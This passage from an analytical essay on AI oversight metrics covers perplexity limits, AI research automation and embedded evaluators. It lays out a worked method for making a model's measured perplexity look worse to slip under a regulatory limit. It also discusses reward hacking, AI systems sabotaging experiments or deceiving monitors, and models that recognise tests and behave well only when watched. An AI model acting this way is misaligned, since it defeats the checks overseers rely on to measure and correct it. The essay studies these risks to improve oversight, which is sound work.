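If the same held for the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. That might still be worthwhile, and Ivanov suggests it could even be the right amount. But companies that could not improve their pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else, so past data may overstate the slowdown.

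The two kinds of measure also differ for 2026, as capability indices have not accelerated nearly as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. A model might predict text much better without making equally good use of a long chain of reasoning. Until somebody tests this hypothesis, nobody knows how much extra ability a given fall in loss represents.

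### Making a model look worse

English hospitals gamed their targets to look better, whereas a company subject to a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse. Kaplan thinks this would be easy. Customers pay for a model that does their work, not for a low loss, so the company could raise the model's loss with almost no effect on sales. It could lower the model's score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying.

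In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. A milder version would be enough to get round a limit. Suppose the limit requires a log-perplexity of at least 0.70, and a model's true log-perplexity is 0.69. Its developer trains it to give a probability of one in a billion to a token that makes up a thousandth of the test text. Each time that token appears, it adds 20.7 to the total, which raises the average by about 0.02, to 0.71. The model now officially complies, and the developer can undo the change in later training.

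An inspector who examined the results token by token would notice that trick, but others would be harder to prove. A developer could change how quickly the model learns at the end of pretraining, or train it partly for another objective, and give an honest reason for either. The problem is closer to Goodhart's law than to fraud, because the link between loss and ability would weaken even if nobody intended to cheat.

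Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit might make AI less safe. Companies would build smaller pretrained models and rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of kinds of tasks, and a fault in any of them can have this effect. In its automated tests of four models for misbehaviour, where a lower score is better, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest pretraining of the four, scored 2.67.

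Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only because of the test. OpenAI has a serious concern that, as loss falls, its models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives overseers less to read. But Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too. Both arguments are plausible, and the published data are too limited to determine which risk is greater.

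Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly thinks progress in monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as performance.

### Measuring the automation of AI research

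Many researchers fear that AI systems will soon do most of the work of building their successors, faster than people can check it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking this automation. It focuses on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more code than people can read, or narrow it by freeing researchers' time and supplying better monitoring tools.

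These six metrics have the most direct bearing on oversight:

| Metric | What it would reveal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys on AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still control choices such as which model to train or release | Among the easiest |
| Lists of what AI systems may do | Which actions need no human approval | Among the easiest |
| Tracking of researchers' time | How many hours people spend checking AI's work | Fairly easy, but raises privacy concerns |
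| Count of subversion incidents | How often AI systems try to sabotage real experiments or hide misbehaviour | Needs a definition and a way to detect them |
| Planted sabotage | What share of deliberate attempts the company's safeguards catch | Needs a realistic copy of the company's systems |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | How many errors get past people | Needs long-term tracking of AI's output |

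The last metric is the hardest but comes closest to measuring the gap itself. Suppose a company's staff can review 4,000 changes to its code each month:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Changes written by AI each month | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Changes that people review | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Defects left in reviewed changes | 2% | 1% |
| Defects in unreviewed changes | 5% | 4% |
| Total defects left in the code each month | 380 | 1,480 |

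In the second year, AI writes better code and reviewers spend as much time on it as before. But the number of defects almost quadruples, because people now check 10 per cent of the changes instead of 40 per cent. A company that reported only the overall defect rate would show a slight improvement, from 3.8 to 3.7 per cent.

Other metrics concern how much research AI does. Companies could easily report how many researchers they employ, how they divide their computing power, and what share of research spending goes to computing instead of salaries. Outsiders can estimate some of these figures from public sources. However, the metrics are indirect. For example, computing's share of spending would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if chips became more expensive.

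Counts of output are even less reliable. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents more than doubled what individual researchers achieve, which would be a large effect but much less than eightfold. Benchmarks are easier to compare but go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

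### Reporting in confidence

Chan and colleagues want governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. They suggest starting with AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, and computing and spending. A company that published how it divides its computing power would tell competitors about its plans, and detailed records of how researchers spend their time would expose individuals. Companies that had to publish their subversion incidents would also have a reason not to look for them.

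A total can hide from a government that one company has an urgent problem. Suppose four companies report two incidents each and a fifth reports 42. The total is 50, the same as if each had reported ten. A total also provides little confidentiality when there are very few companies. If there were only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. It would be better to give regulators each company's figure and publish only the total.

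Confidential reports still come from the companies. Police forces also supply their own crime counts, but outsiders can compare those counts with victim surveys. A public survey could not provide a similar check on how often AI systems sabotage experiments inside a company, because the public would not know.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can check such figures only if a company lets them in. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access resembling an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks, in *An update on independent evaluators*. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The two arrangements differ in several ways:

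| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

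METR seems to have the stronger position at Anthropic, because employee-like access lets evaluators investigate unexpected problems that an agreed scope might exclude. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so outsiders depend heavily on METR's judgment. OpenAI's four organisations could notice one another's mistakes if their subjects overlap.

Even a narrow redaction can remove the most useful figures. METR published a graph of Anthropic's capability scores. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws it with different trend lines and complains that METR could share almost none of the relevant data. The choice of lines affected how sudden the acceleration looked, and readers could not determine how sudden it was without the missing numbers. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that the unredacted report also contained Anthropic's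 perplexity scores, though he had no inside information. Anthropic released its loss curve soon afterwards, which suggests that companies can sometimes publish more than they first think.

Delays matter more for an early warning than for an ordinary statistic. If OpenAI's loss kept falling at its 2026 rate, it would drop by about 0.04 in three months. A report on the model with a loss of 0.73, if delayed by three months, could appear after the company had reached 0.70, the level at which Pachocki expects new dangers.

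The companies chose their evaluators and set the terms, and could presumably end the arrangement. An evaluator who fears losing access is under some of the same pressure as a statistician whose president fires people over unwelcome figures. A law that guaranteed access and let evaluators report directly to a regulator would reduce that pressure without requiring companies to publish their secrets.

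### Testing a precursor before the event

Near misses are the best available substitute for data on catastrophes that have not happened. The Hugging Face break-in caused harm, and for someone worried about a permanent loss of control it was also a near miss. Near misses are common enough to count, and researchers can check whether a proposed precursor predicts them.

Anyone using near misses as an early warning would first need to know how many go unnoticed. A company can estimate this by planting sabotage and counting how much of it is caught, much as ecologists estimate fish populations by releasing marked fish and counting how many they catch again. Suppose the company plants 200 attempts to get round its safeguards and its monitoring catches 180, or 90%. If it also records 900 real attempts, there were probably about 1,000. Without this correction, a company that improved its monitoring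 would appear to have a growing problem because it would record more attempts. The estimate is too low if real attempts are harder to spot than planted ones.

Researchers could then test the precursor. Before each new model came into use, its developer would record how many near misses per million tasks it expected, based on the model's loss or on how much of its work people would review. If these predictions repeatedly came true, the precursor would deserve more trust. Predictions matter because almost everything about AI is changing at once, so two trends that coincide may be unrelated. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply five months before the Hugging Face break-in, but so much else changed in those months that the timing proves very little. Pachocki's expectation about 0.68 to 0.70 is a prediction, although "transformative capabilities" is too vague to be clearly wrong. The AI researcher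 Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

A precursor may predict one part of the danger but not another. In Anthropic's tests, the models with the strongest pretraining misbehaved least. If that result holds up, an AI system with lower pretraining loss might attempt sabotage less often but do more damage when it succeeds, so the number of near misses could fall even as the danger rose.

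An imaginary chain of events shows how far the evidence can go:

| Step | Expected number a year | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems try to get round a safeguard | 1,000 | Recorded attempts, corrected with planted ones |
| Monitoring misses the attempt | 100 | Planted attempts |
| Other security measures also fail | 5 | Planted attempts |
| The result is a catastrophe | Between 0.0005 and 0.5 | Opinion |

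The last line assumes that between one in 10,000 and one in ten of the remaining failures would end in catastrophe. Near misses cannot narrow this range, because none of them ended in catastrophe. The result therefore ranges from one catastrophe every 2,000 years to one every two years. Whatever the true figure, better monitoring would reduce the risk as long as the chance of catastrophe after a failure stayed the same. But more capable systems could probably do more harm after escaping, so that chance is likely to rise even as the figures for the earlier steps improve.

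The steps may also be related. The table assumes that other security measures stop 95 per cent of the attempts that monitoring misses, but a system clever enough to deceive the monitor may also be unusually good at defeating them. If it always defeated them, 100 attempts would get through each year instead of five.

The most serious difficulty is that an AI system might recognise a test. *Notes* describes an experiment by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor with 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the alignment tests looked fake. A system that wanted to escape and knew when people were watching would have a reason to behave well until it was likely to succeed. Its record, like that of a safe system, would contain no near misses.
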